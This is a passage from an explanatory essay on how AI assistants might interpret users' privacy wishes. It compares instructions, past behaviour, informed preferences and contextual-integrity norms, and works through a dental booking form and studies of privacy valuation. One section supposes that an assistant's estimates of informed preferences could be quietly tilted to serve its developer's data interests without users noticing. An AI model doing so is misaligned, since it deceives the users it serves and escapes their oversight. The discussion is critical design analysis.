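A newer Californian law, the Opt Me Out Act, requires every browser, on computers and phones, to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency, in *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026), says that opting out without a signal can be exhausting because people have to visit websites individually and work through complex procedures. According to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025), the setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure". IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal* adds that a browser maker that sends the signal is not liable if a website ignores it. The agency may also write detailed regulations, which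 businesses were still waiting for when Mondaq's legal commentary *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the Adtech Ecosystem* appeared.

The European Union's version is at an earlier stage. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people give or refuse consent through machine-readable settings, for example in a browser, and requiring websites to respect those settings. Media companies would be exempt. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

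Lawmakers creating these schemes have had to decide what happens when a user's choice contradicts her general declaration. Under California's regulations, if her opt-out signal conflicts with a setting on a particular site that lets the business sell her data, the business must still honour the signal, but it may tell her about the conflict and ask for her consent. An assistant could adopt the same rule, following the user's standing statement and asking whether she wants to make an exception.

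Global Privacy Control is only partly comparable to a preference stated in the user's own words. It has one fixed meaning, about selling and sharing data, and it doesn't stop a dentist from asking for a phone number. A sentence in the user's own words can cover the phone number, but somebody has to interpret it.

### Vague, costless and out of date

Critics complain that stated preferences are vague. Instructions are less vague, but this user's instruction still depends on what "unless they need it" means. Researchers can test how well an assistant applies such an instruction, but a good score would only show that the assistant usually interprets it as people do.

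The objection that people give up nothing by stating a privacy preference is much weaker when a user's instruction can lose her discounts, but only if she knows about them. If the assistant silently turns down every offer, she loses discounts she never agreed to give up, and leaving the instruction in place is very little evidence of what she prefers. An assistant that reports what it turned down gives her a reason to reconsider, so keeping the instruction becomes stronger evidence of her preference.

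Old instructions are a more serious problem than old attitudes, because an assistant may keep following an instruction that the user has forgotten. For example, a user might tell it to leave her phone number off forms during a week of nuisance calls, and later change her number. If she then enters the new number on many forms herself, the assistant has a good reason to ask whether the instruction still holds, and her answer could cover dozens of future forms.

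The hardest objection is that a user who asks an assistant to protect her privacy, then shares personal information herself, may have changed her mind. Disclosures from before the instruction can't have revoked it, and may be the reason she gave it. Later disclosures are ambiguous, because she may be revoking the instruction or making exceptions that she would not let an assistant make. If she tells the assistant to give a dentist her number, the request is clear and the assistant should follow it. Following what users say means following the latest thing they have said on the subject, except in rare cases when they asked in advance to be held to something earlier.

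### The dentist booking on this view

The assistant leaves the phone number and date of birth blank because the site will accept the booking without them, and the most natural reading is that the business therefore doesn't need them. It then tells her how large a discount the practice offers patients who give a phone number. If she can claim the discount later, that message is enough. If it applies only at booking and is large enough to be worth interrupting her, the assistant should ask her before booking.

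Leaving the number out is also the easier mistake to correct. If she wanted the practice to have it, she can supply it in a minute, whereas she can't take back a number that the practice has already passed on. But an empty field can also do harm if the practice needs to ring her about a cancellation, so the assistant should mention that risk along with the discount.

The marketing box is a harder case for this view than it looks. The user's instruction doesn't mention advertising, so the assistant has to guess her purpose to uncheck the box. The guess is sensible, but acting on it goes beyond following what she said.

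If she had told the assistant only that she cares about privacy, her words would not settle how to fill in nearly all of the form, just as they do not settle the marketing box. Leaving the optional fields blank would be a reasonable default, but entering her phone number would not disobey her, and the assistant would have a much stronger reason to consult her past forms.

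## The case for following what users would want if informed

Suppose a user has told her assistant to withhold her phone number, but for months she has typed it into forms herself. The assistant can treat both the instruction and the habit as evidence of what she would want if she knew where the number went and had time to think. On this view, neither is decisive, because each can be misleading, and the assistant has to work out which informed preference would best explain both.

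On this view, a user may mean what she says about privacy and also have been in a hurry when she chose convenience. But the assistant would have to act on a preference that nobody has observed, so the approach depends on whether that preference exists and how well the assistant can estimate it.

### Informed preference as a target

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that designers could make an AI system follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, her revealed preferences, her informed preferences, her interests, and moral values. A system that follows informed preferences does what the person would want if she were informed and rational, where "rational" means only that she picks suitable means to her ends, whatever they are.

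Gabriel gives several reasons for not relying only on revealed preferences. People choose things that harm them, sometimes because they don't know the effects. They also lower their hopes to fit their circumstances, as the resigned shoppers in the American surveys may have done. And choices reveal preferences only about situations people have faced. Few users have had to decide whether software should remember a diagnosis, so their past behaviour is little evidence of what they would want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that clicks alone are not enough to align a system with people's values.

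An experiment with AI-written messages suggests how much the two kinds of preference can differ. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Can Humans Oversee Agents to Prevent Privacy Leakage?*, asked 300 people to write a message such as an email reply, then compare it with an AI agent's version that contained sensitive details. 48% preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. The researchers then explained the privacy norms that applied and asked how harmful it would be to share each detail. By those ratings, harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in people's own drafts to 38.4% in the versions they chose, or 55.0% if "both are good" counts as accepting the agent's version. One man preferred the agent's draft because it was well structured, then rated the confidential work information in it as very harmful to share. Telling people that a detail breaks a norm may push them to call it harmful,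 so the true gap could be smaller.

Gabriel doesn't settle on informed preferences either. To estimate them, a designer has to correct the preferences people show, and can't work out the corrections from observation alone. A well-informed person can also want to harm herself or others. For example, a student who understood exactly what would happen to a friend's email address might still trade it for a pizza. An assistant that follows informed preferences therefore needs a separate limit on what it does with other people's data.

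### Inferring what users want from inconsistent choices

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips to explain why online platforms misread their users. The guest may want the host to refill the bowl, or may hope the host takes it away. The paper's model divides each user into an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and a thoughtful self, which decides the rest of the time. The model treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's actual ones.

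Suppose each item has a chance p of hooking a user's impulsive self, and after each item there is a chance q that her thoughtful self still wants more. On average, her thoughtful self wants 1/(1 − q) items, and the user consumes another p/(1 − p). If q is 0.9, she wants ten items. If p is 0.8, she consumes 14, and if the platform finds content that raises p to 0.9, she consumes 19. A platform that measured only consumption would record an improvement, but she would have gained nothing from the extra five items and lost whatever else she could have done with the time they took.

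The platform in this model aims only to serve its users' welfare, so its error comes from misreading them, not from greed. A well-meaning assistant could make the same error by repeatedly entering users' phone numbers on forms because they kept letting it. The comparison is loose, since typing a phone number once is not much like a binge, but a button that dismisses an interruption probably appeals to users' impulses in a similar way.

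Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey a few users and use the answers to judge how far to trust their much larger records of behaviour. They also suggest learning from how users respond to design changes. If many people leave as soon as a platform suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there. The equivalent for privacy would be to make refusing easier and count how many people stop accepting. The researchers warn that designers need some prior idea of how a design change affects people, because they can't learn this from the data.

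### Which choices should count

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) also tried to do without hidden selves, by defining a person's welfare by her choices alone. Roughly, she is better off with one option than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she chooses one today and the other tomorrow, their theory doesn't rank the two options unless there is a good reason to discard one of the choices.

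They think the best reason to disregard a person's choice is that she misunderstood her options, perhaps because she wasn't paying attention or wrongly predicted the consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, which doesn't show that they don't mind being hit by a car from the right. Similarly, a user who entered her date of birth because she mistook an optional field for a required one has not shown that she was willing to share it, so an assistant should ignore that form when judging what she wants to share.

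Bernheim and Rangel also have to separate the thing chosen from the conditions of choosing, such as which option was the default. They suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car would still be red, but the circumstances of choosing it would change. This test suits an assistant because the user has handed over the decision. If the assistant fills in a form, the user still gets the marketing calls that follow a disclosure, but she no longer has to find the refuse button, so her past wish to avoid that bother shouldn't count.

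Counting choices is a poor substitute for this kind of sorting. A user might accept tracking on 300 websites that hide the refuse button and refuse it on the only three that show it. Most of her choices favour tracking, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that people may decide best under conditions they rarely meet.

They are just as wary of using people's choices about their own choices to settle a conflict. An instruction to an assistant is such a choice. The user gives it when she is not filling in the forms it covers, and the dispute is about whether that distance improves her judgement or makes her forget what she needs. An assistant may have good reasons to obey the instruction, but her pattern of choices is not one of them.

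### A worked example

Probability gives a way to combine what users say about privacy with what they click. In an example with invented numbers, half of 2,000 users mind a particular disclosure. When refusing takes four steps, 80% of those who mind accept anyway, and when it takes one step, 20% do. Among those who don't mind, 95% accept in both cases.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, can be applied here by counting. With four steps, 1,750 users accept, of whom 800 (46%) mind and 950 don't. With one step, 1,150 accept, of whom 200 (17%) mind.

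Now suppose the assistant also knows what each user said beforehand. Of the users who mind, 80% had said so. Of the users who don't mind, 30% had said they did, perhaps because it seemed the proper answer. The assistant can then limit its count to users who said they minded and later accepted.

| Invented numbers | Refusing takes four steps | Refusing takes one step |
|---|---|---|
| Mind, and accept | 800 | 200 |
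| Don't mind, and accept | 950 | 950 |
| Chance that a user who accepts minds | 46% | 17% |
| Mind, had said so, and accept | 640 | 160 |
| Don't mind, had said they did, and accept | 285 | 285 |
| Chance that a user who said she minded and then accepts does mind | 69% | 36% |

Before seeing any evidence, the assistant would put the chance that a user minds the disclosure at 50%. An acceptance changes this estimate a lot when refusing is easy, but barely when it is tedious. Refusals are more informative in both cases. Of the people who refuse when it takes four steps, 80% mind the disclosure, compared with 94% of those who refuse when it takes one.

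The last three rows of the table assume that the statement and the click are independent given the user's type. Among users who mind, those who said so are assumed to be exactly as likely to accept as those who kept quiet, and the same holds among users who don't mind. This could easily be false, because people who speak up about privacy may also be the ones who take the trouble to refuse. In the extreme case, the 200 users who mind but accept the one-step request are the same 200 who never said anything, so nobody who minds has both spoken up and accepted, and the 36% falls to zero. If all 200 had spoken up, it would rise to 41%. The four-step figure is much less sensitive, because most of the people who speak up accept anyway. If everyone who kept quiet accepted, it would fall only from 69% to 68%.

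The starting proportion matters as well. If one user in ten minded instead of half, the 69% would drop to 20%.

The estimate also does not settle what the assistant should do, because a user can mind a disclosure and still want what she gets in return. Suppose she gets nothing in return, and that sharing something against her wishes is three times as bad as withholding something she would have shared. The assistant should then share only if the chance that she minds is below 25%. In the table, the chance is that low only for users who accepted when refusing took one step and whose earlier statements are unknown to the assistant.

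### Where the numbers would come from

A real designer would see only that acceptance fell from 87.5% to 57.5% of all users when refusing became easier, not how many of the users who mind will accept. The four steps may have been wearing down people who minded, or hardly anyone may have minded and people may be clicking the new refuse button without much thought. Gabriel notes that this is a general problem with inferring goals from behaviour, since many different sets of goals would explain the same actions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that simplicity can't even rule out the hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

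Boltzmann rationality, a common model in machine learning, avoids the problem by assuming that people make random errors. It sets the probability of choosing an option in proportion to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected value to the person and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. In the invented example, users who mind disclosure accept it by four to one when refusing takes four steps, and refuse it by four to one when refusing takes one. With β fixed and the steps left out, the model would imply that the same people liked disclosure in the first case and disliked it just as strongly in the second. Random error is the wrong explanation, because the extra steps push everyone towards accepting.

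Assistants need more informative evidence of what users want. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an assistant explain what data an action would use, who would receive it and what the user would gain before asking for feedback. The assistant would then use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the user's preferences after each response. The proposal has not yet been tested. It also allows the assistant to start from permissions the user has given to other apps, so its estimate would build in the same clicks that need explaining.

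### Whether there is a preference to find

Some economists doubt that people have an informed preference to estimate. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. They argue that this "preference purification" assumes that each person contains an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, and that ordinary psychology only interferes with it. They also object that defenders of the approach take this agent's rationality for granted and never explain how it reasons.

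In one experiment, students who already owned a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is mistaken.

They then imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how good the fruit is for him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his values don't settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, better reasoning won't either, and it isn't irrational for him to take whichever is displayed more prominently.

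A user may know exactly what a shop will do with her birthday and still be torn between a small discount and a small intrusion on her privacy. If she shares it when the discount is in large type but withholds it when the warning is in large type, giving her more information won't reveal which choice reflects her real preference.

But Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes whatever the person's tastes, such as paying more than necessary when energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices. Users make similar mistakes when they take an optional field for a required one, or give up data for a discount they could have had without it. Defenders of purification can also reply that they need only the rest of what the person thinks, not an inner agent. Suppose a user hates sales calls, knows that a shop makes them, gives it her number in a rush and regrets it that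 evening. Her own attitudes are enough to show that giving out the number was out of character.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* helps to show where the disagreement lies by sorting theories of welfare according to the principle they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some rely on the principle that a person's preferences should not vary with context, and others on the principle that the consumer is sovereign. When people's choices do vary with context, a theory can't fully satisfy both.

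The criticism therefore limits the view but does not refute it. An assistant can correct for a user's false beliefs and for effort it now handles on her behalf. If she is well informed and still torn, she may have no informed preference to discover, and the assistant should ask her or follow her instruction instead of confidently estimating one.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that even perfectly estimating someone's preferences would mean estimating the wrong thing. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call alignment with informed preferences a partial solution because it can deal with people who change their minds after learning something or thinking harder, but not with people whose values have drifted or adapted to their surroundings.

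A user might guard her medical history closely, then stop caring who knows it after two years with an assistant that remembers everything. If she was equally well informed at both times, asking what she would want if informed doesn't show which attitude to follow. Assuming that the later one counts would be risky, because the assistant helped bring it about.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with the standards of its role, which they think society should work out collectively. They suggest that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting applies in another. It also leaves hard choices to the user and respects other people's values as well as the user's. The assistant should check with the user whose attitude has changed, and these standards explain why better than informed preference does.

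Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant following their standards would still have to learn each user's preferences to help her well, so the estimates remain necessary. Under their standards, a person's values can also take priority over her immediate request, which gives an assistant considerable room to overrule her. On a matter as small as a phone number, an assistant that follows its role and one that follows informed preferences would probably behave alike.

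### Whose idea of an informed user

An assistant that follows informed preferences has to estimate what a user would want if she were informed, and the company that builds it has a great deal of influence over that estimate. A developer that profits from collecting more data could train its assistant to model a user who understands how much memory improves its answers but hasn't thought about what a data breach would expose. The estimate could then favour the developer even if it attributed no false beliefs to the user. Users can check whether an assistant obeyed an instruction, but not what they would have agreed to if they were better informed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whose preferences, goals and well-being an assistant should serve, and an assistant that estimates informed preferences could serve its developer's interests without anyone noticing.

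Developers can also bias an assistant that copies behaviour, by designing the screens that produce the behaviour, but users can see those screens. An assistant's estimates of informed preferences are less visible, so they need some other safeguard. Bernheim and Rangel suggest one when they discuss which choices to discard. They would label doubtful choices provisionally suspect, so that a critic could put them back and see whether the conclusion changed. An assistant could similarly tell the user which facts it relied on and what it would have done without them. Researchers could also compare its estimates with what users say they want after reading the same facts.

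Under a stricter safeguard, the assistant could rely on the estimate to withhold more than the user's words require, but would have to ask before sharing more. This would remove the developer's most obvious way to profit from an estimate that favours sharing. Some users would lose small benefits or have to answer tiresome questions, and a developer that imposed the rule on people who didn't want it could be accused of paternalism.

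### The dentist booking on this view

The assistant starts by reading the practice's privacy notice. If the practice promises to use phone numbers only for reminders and urgent changes, that favours taking the discount, but many notices are vague, and the assistant learns little from those.

Her past forms are weaker evidence than one might expect from their number, because the assistant doesn't know whether she noticed that the fields were optional. One form on which she skipped a clearly labelled optional field might be better evidence than dozens that she completed in full.

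Her instruction is better evidence, but on this view it is still only evidence. If the notice were reassuring and the discount large, an assistant that followed the view strictly would enter her number even though the form doesn't require it. That is hard to defend when the assistant can ask her. If it has good reason to think she would agree, it can explain why in a sentence and let her decide. It should enter the number without asking only if she has told it to use its own judgement about such offers.

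The assistant leaves the date of birth blank, since the user can give it at reception if the dentist wants it. The marketing box is the easiest choice on the form, because she probably wouldn't choose advertising if she noticed the box.

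## The case for following social norms about information

A user's habits, instructions and informed preferences don't show what other people would accept being shared about them. If her assistant drafts a message that mentions her sister's divorce, it could instead follow the norms of the setting, such as the expectation that people keep a relative's confidences.

The best-known theory of social norms about information is contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004) proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* because older theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about surveillance in public places, where nobody is hiding anything.

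### Judging a flow of information

Each setting has its own norms about which information people may share. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary.

An evaluator judges a flow of information by describing it in five parts and comparing it with the norms of the setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists the parts as the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty. The table describes two flows from the dentist booking, assuming the practice hires an advertising firm to send its marketing messages.

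| | Booking | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient, through her assistant | The dental practice |
| Recipient | The dental practice | An advertising firm |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Phone number | Phone number |
| Condition | The practice uses it to arrange her care | She left a ticked box alone |

Under contextual integrity, giving a dentist a patient's phone number for a booking is appropriate, because patients expect their dentist to be able to reach them. It is inappropriate for the dentist to pass the number to advertisers, because patients don't expect that, and a box that somebody else ticked is a poor substitute for their permission. A rule that sorted data into sensitive and harmless would treat both uses alike, because they involve the same phone number.

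The theory works less well if the practice sends the adverts itself, because the number goes to the same recipient as before and only its use differs. Nissenbaum's five parts don't include use, although a collaborator has urged her to add it and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. For now, an assistant would have to write the use into the condition, as in the table's entry for the booking.

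A flow that breaks an existing norm can still be justified. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of the norm, then weighs the interests of everyone affected, wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting. In healthcare, for example, patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which can endanger other people's health as well as their own. The dentist's discount for a phone number could pass this test if having the numbers serves dental care by reducing missed appointments, but it could fail if the practice mainly wants a longer mailing list.

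Nissenbaum objects to the idea of trading privacy for convenience because it depends on defining privacy as stopping the flow of information. When a dentist who needs to ring a patient receives her phone number, the patient gains convenience and loses no privacy. On this view, privacy and convenience conflict only when a convenient flow of information also breaks a norm.

### Other people's information

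The strongest reason for an assistant to follow social norms is that much of the information it handles is about people other than the user. A user who shares a friend's secret to save time leaves the friend to bear the risk, just as the students did when they traded their friends' email addresses for pizza.

*User Perceptions of Privacy and Helpfulness in LLM Responses to Privacy-Sensitive Scenarios* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how easily an AI model can break norms about information when it drafts messages for everyday tasks. In one scenario, Jane wants a Facebook post about her recent life, and the draft includes details of an interview she did with Alex for work. Four of the five people who rated it said they would be unlikely to use it, and one pointed out that it could harm Alex. In another, John tells a friend about his day, and the draft gives the size of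 a client's tax refund. Four of five raters said that this did not respect privacy norms at all.

Social norms offer an assistant a workable way to protect other people without refusing to mention them, because people already distinguish between describing a friend's troubles to a counsellor and posting them online. Never mentioning other people would be simpler, but then the assistant couldn't reply to a wedding invitation. It also couldn't ask everyone in an email thread for permission. Researchers have begun to test AI models on this problem, for example with *IDP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on protecting other people's information.

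### When the user has said nothing, or is tired

Norms can also guide an assistant before it knows anything about its user. In *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, Warin, Tang and colleagues asked 944 smart-speaker owners in Germany and Singapore how much a speaker should reveal aloud if they were alone or with a partner, friend, coworker or boss. After a request to pay the children's allowance, for instance, the speaker could confirm only the payment, include the amount, or read out the account numbers as well.

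The situation predicted participants' choices much better than their age, gender, education or general concern about privacy. One extra point on a seven-point scale of privacy concern lowered the odds of choosing a more revealing reply by 9%. The odds fell by 59% in scenarios where the user was misleading the other person, for example by inventing an excuse to turn down an invitation. A boss's presence lowered them by 30% compared with a partner's, even after adjusting for how close the participant was to each, which fits Nissenbaum's emphasis on people's roles. The choices were hypothetical and reflected personal preferences, so they don't prove that everyone shares a norm. But they suggest that an assistant with a new user can learn more from who else is present than from whether the user says she cares about privacy.

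The assistant also has to know which society's norms apply. In scenarios about money, about 60% of the German participants chose the least revealing reply, compared with about 40% of those in Singapore. Warin and colleagues gave the same scenarios to three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models' choices did not differ significantly between prompts that named Germany and prompts that named Singapore. All three models are now old, and newer ones may adjust better to the country.

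Norms also have the advantage of not changing when a user is tired. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that clearer privacy policies would not fix the practice of asking for consent, because that practice assumes people can understand every relevant fact each time they deal with a website. She wanted the norms of each setting to limit what websites may collect and pass on. An assistant that applied such limits would untick the marketing box as reliably on the fiftieth form as on the first.

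### What people expect of chatbots

Contextual integrity implies that people should care who receives information and what it is about. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 300 American ChatGPT users each read 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios differed in the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the conversation topic and the safeguards. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them.

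The recipient made no detectable difference, whether it was a hospital, an insurer or a big technology company. The purpose, topic and location made no detectable difference either. Participants objected less when they knew about the data collection, when the conversations were anonymous, or when software had removed identifying details, though not every safeguard affected both ratings.

These safeguards are transmission principles, so the result supports one of Nissenbaum's five parts and casts doubt on some of the others. It also differs from two earlier studies of this kind that she cites, in which people were sensitive to all five. Most participants may have disliked any sharing of their chats, since the average appropriateness rating was only 38. They may also have stopped noticing details after reading many nearly identical paragraphs. Even the largest effect, from collecting data without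 telling people, lowered the rating by only about four points. Participants rated being told about the collection almost the same as being asked for consent beforehand, so the study is weak evidence that consent itself matters to them.

Another finding from the same survey fits the theory better. Participants rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than emails, yet they were far more willing to let a chatbot personalise its answers using their chat history (63 out of 100, on average) than using their email (17). Sensitivity alone can't explain this difference, but it makes sense if people mind information leaving the setting where they first shared it, as happens when an assistant gets access to an inbox.

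### Disagreement over the same draft

If people disagree about what the norms are, an assistant can't simply follow them. Wu and colleagues tested for such disagreement with 94 Americans and 90 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of tasks that involve private information. GPT-5, prompted to protect privacy, drafted one response to each scenario. Each participant judged the drafts for five scenarios, giving 470 evaluations in all, and at least five people judged each draft.

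In 78% of the evaluations, participants said the draft mostly or completely complied with privacy norms, and in 83% that it respected their own preferences. But people who judged the same draft often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.67 as poor. One draft, a text to a friend about Jane's day, named two of her clients. One participant said this violated core norms of Jane's profession, while another said it broke no norms.

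The researchers then had five AI models judge the drafts, five times each. Developers often use AI judges instead of people because they are cheaper. The models agreed with one another fairly well, with a score of 0.78, but were much worse at predicting the average human rating.

| AI judge | Agreement with itself | Correlation with people on privacy | Correlation with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
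| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The three best judges did moderately well on privacy. No judge could have matched the human average exactly, because an average of about five people who disagree this much is unreliable. Newer models may come closer, but a judge that always gives the same verdict can't represent people's disagreement, even if it predicts their average well.

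Participants hardly agreed more about norms than about their own preferences, which is the study's most important result for contextual integrity. All the raters gave the same answer about norms in 12% of scenarios, and about their personal preferences in 4%. If norms were social facts that most people knew, the gap should have been much larger. Unanimity is a demanding test, because "mostly" and "completely" would count as different answers. Even so, the study suggests that norms leave many ordinary messages undecided.

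### Norms that lag or drift

New technologies often arrive before there are any norms for them. Nissenbaum once addressed this problem for web searches by comparing them to research in a public library, where librarians keep readers' records confidential. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, objects that a norm gets its authority from the setting that shaped it and has none elsewhere. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that the same comparison could justify Google demanding a driving licence before each search, because libraries ask for proof of identity before issuing a card.

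An assistant that remembers conversations poses the same problem, because it resembles a secretary, a doctor's file and a diary, which have very different norms. Nissenbaum has since written that evaluators don't need a comparison and can instead describe the information flow and directly assess the interests, values and purposes involved. That is reasonable, but it replaces a norm that people already follow with the evaluator's own judgement, and an assistant's evaluator is probably its developer.

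Existing norms can also be bad. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, worries about technology that reinforces injustice without breaking any entrenched norm. Nissenbaum accepts that critics may see such norms as serving the powerful, and hopes that her evaluation method will expose the "tyranny of convention".

Diamantis's most serious objection is that companies can change norms gradually. Each step departs so little from current practice that nobody complains, and the result becomes the standard for judging the next step. He is writing about courts, but a popular assistant could have the same effect much faster. One tired user who gives a phone number doesn't shift a norm, but if an assistant entered phone numbers on millions of forms by default, businesses would come to expect them, and its developer could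 then say it was only following the norm.

### A floor under personal preferences

Even a good norm can be wrong for a particular user. Most patients readily give their dentist a phone number, but a woman hiding from a violent former partner may have good reason not to. Diamantis cites research by Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that analyses based on norms can miss the needs of vulnerable people. Other users want less privacy than most people do. Someone who talks openly about her diabetes may want her assistant to mention it when asking colleagues to cover a shift.

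Defenders can reply that norms should set a floor and personal preferences should decide everything above it. Nissenbaum's theory allows this, because a norm can include consent as a condition. If the norm is that health information reaches colleagues only if the patient agrees, an assistant that mentions the diabetes at her request is following the norm. The same norm would bar it from mentioning a coworker's diabetes without the coworker's agreement, however useful that would be to the user.

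A minimum standard based on social norms has to be low, because the participants in Wu and colleagues' study disagreed so much. It could rule out disclosures that nearly everyone rejects, such as telling a friend the size of a client's tax refund, and leave disputed cases to the user when only her own information is at stake. When people disagree about sharing someone else's information, the assistant has more reason to leave it out or ask the user first.

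In the dentist booking, healthcare norms allow the practice to have the user's phone number and date of birth, but they don't require her to give either when the form makes them optional. The assistant therefore follows her instruction and leaves both fields blank. Without an instruction, it could reasonably have filled in both. Either way, it clears the marketing box unless she asks for the messages. If the practice offered a bigger discount for the phone numbers of three friends, the assistant should not supply them from her contact list, even if she has always done so herself.

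## Why people disclose what they say they want to protect

A user who says she wants to keep her birthday private might still give it to a shop for several reasons. She may not much mind who knows it. She may mind, but give more weight to an immediate discount than to junk mail months later. She may not know what the shop will do with the date, or she may fill in the field without noticing that it is for her birthday. A single disclosure is consistent with all of these explanations, but they lead to different further predictions and different conclusions about what the assistant should do.

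| Explanation | What it predicts | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | She makes the same choice however the shop presents the offer | Follow the choice |
| Temptation by an immediate reward | She plans to withhold the date, gives it when the reward is at hand, and would welcome a way to bind herself | Hold to the earlier commitment |
| Uncertainty about harm | She changes her mind when she learns more, and would welcome a way to postpone or undo the choice | Keep the disclosure reversible |
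| Not noticing | She changes her mind when someone points out the disclosure | Point it out |

An assistant that mistakes temptation for indifference will keep choosing convenience for a user who still wants privacy, while one that makes the opposite mistake will hold her to a remark she no longer cares about. Different explanations can also apply to the same person on different days or for different data.

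### Indifference

If people simply place little value on privacy, that value should be about the same whether they are selling it or buying it. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports a test of this at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Research assistants offered women entering two clothes shops a gift card for filling in a short survey, and 349 took part. The survey was a decoy, and the researchers wanted to see whether the women would choose a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to their names.

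Some women received one of the cards and could swap it for the other. Others received neither and chose between them after reading a sheet that described one card first.

| Starting point | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Given the $10 card | 37 of 71 (52%) |
| Given neither, $10 card described first | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| Given neither, $12 card described first | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Given the $12 card | 6 of 62 (10%) |

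All these women had the same two options, $10 with anonymity or $12 without it, but those who started with anonymity were five times as likely to end up with it as those who started without it. Standard economic theory predicts roughly the same split in every group, because the researchers had assigned the women to groups at random and kept both bins of cards within reach, so swapping took only a moment. The order of the descriptions seemed to matter too, but that difference was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.056).

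Acquisti and colleagues estimated from these percentages that people ask 5.47 times as much to give up privacy as they would pay to obtain it, compared with an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary goods. Participants didn't name prices. The researchers instead assumed that everyone who chose anonymity valued it at $2 and that everyone else valued it at nothing, which gives averages of $1.04 and $0.19. If everyone else had valued it at $1, the ratio would have been only about 1.4. The percentages are much firmer evidence because they don't depend on that assumption.

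About 48% of the women who started with an anonymous card gave it up for an extra $2, while about 10% of those who started without anonymity paid $2 for it. If nobody would have done both, roughly 42% were indifferent and would have kept whichever card they were given. Their choice depended mostly on which card they started with, so an observer who saw only one version of the offer would infer that they valued anonymity differently than an observer who saw the other.

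The researchers mainly attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They also report a suggestion by Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, that people ask a high price to signal that their dignity is not for sale. If Frederick is right, the high price isn't a mistake, and averaging it with the low one would misrepresent what people think.

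The experiment was limited to women at one mall, a difference of $2, and purchase records that only researchers would see. But an assistant creates the same kind of starting point whenever it prepares a form. It can leave out the user's phone number and tell her that adding it would save $5, or fill in the number and tell her that removing it would cost $5. The first asks her to sell some privacy, and the second asks her to buy the same privacy back. More users would probably keep the number private in the first case, so a record of their choices would partly reflect how the assistant had drafted the form.

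About half the women took the money from either starting point, and an assistant should follow the choices of people like them. It can identify such people only if it has seen the same user choose from more than one starting point.

### Temptation by an immediate reward

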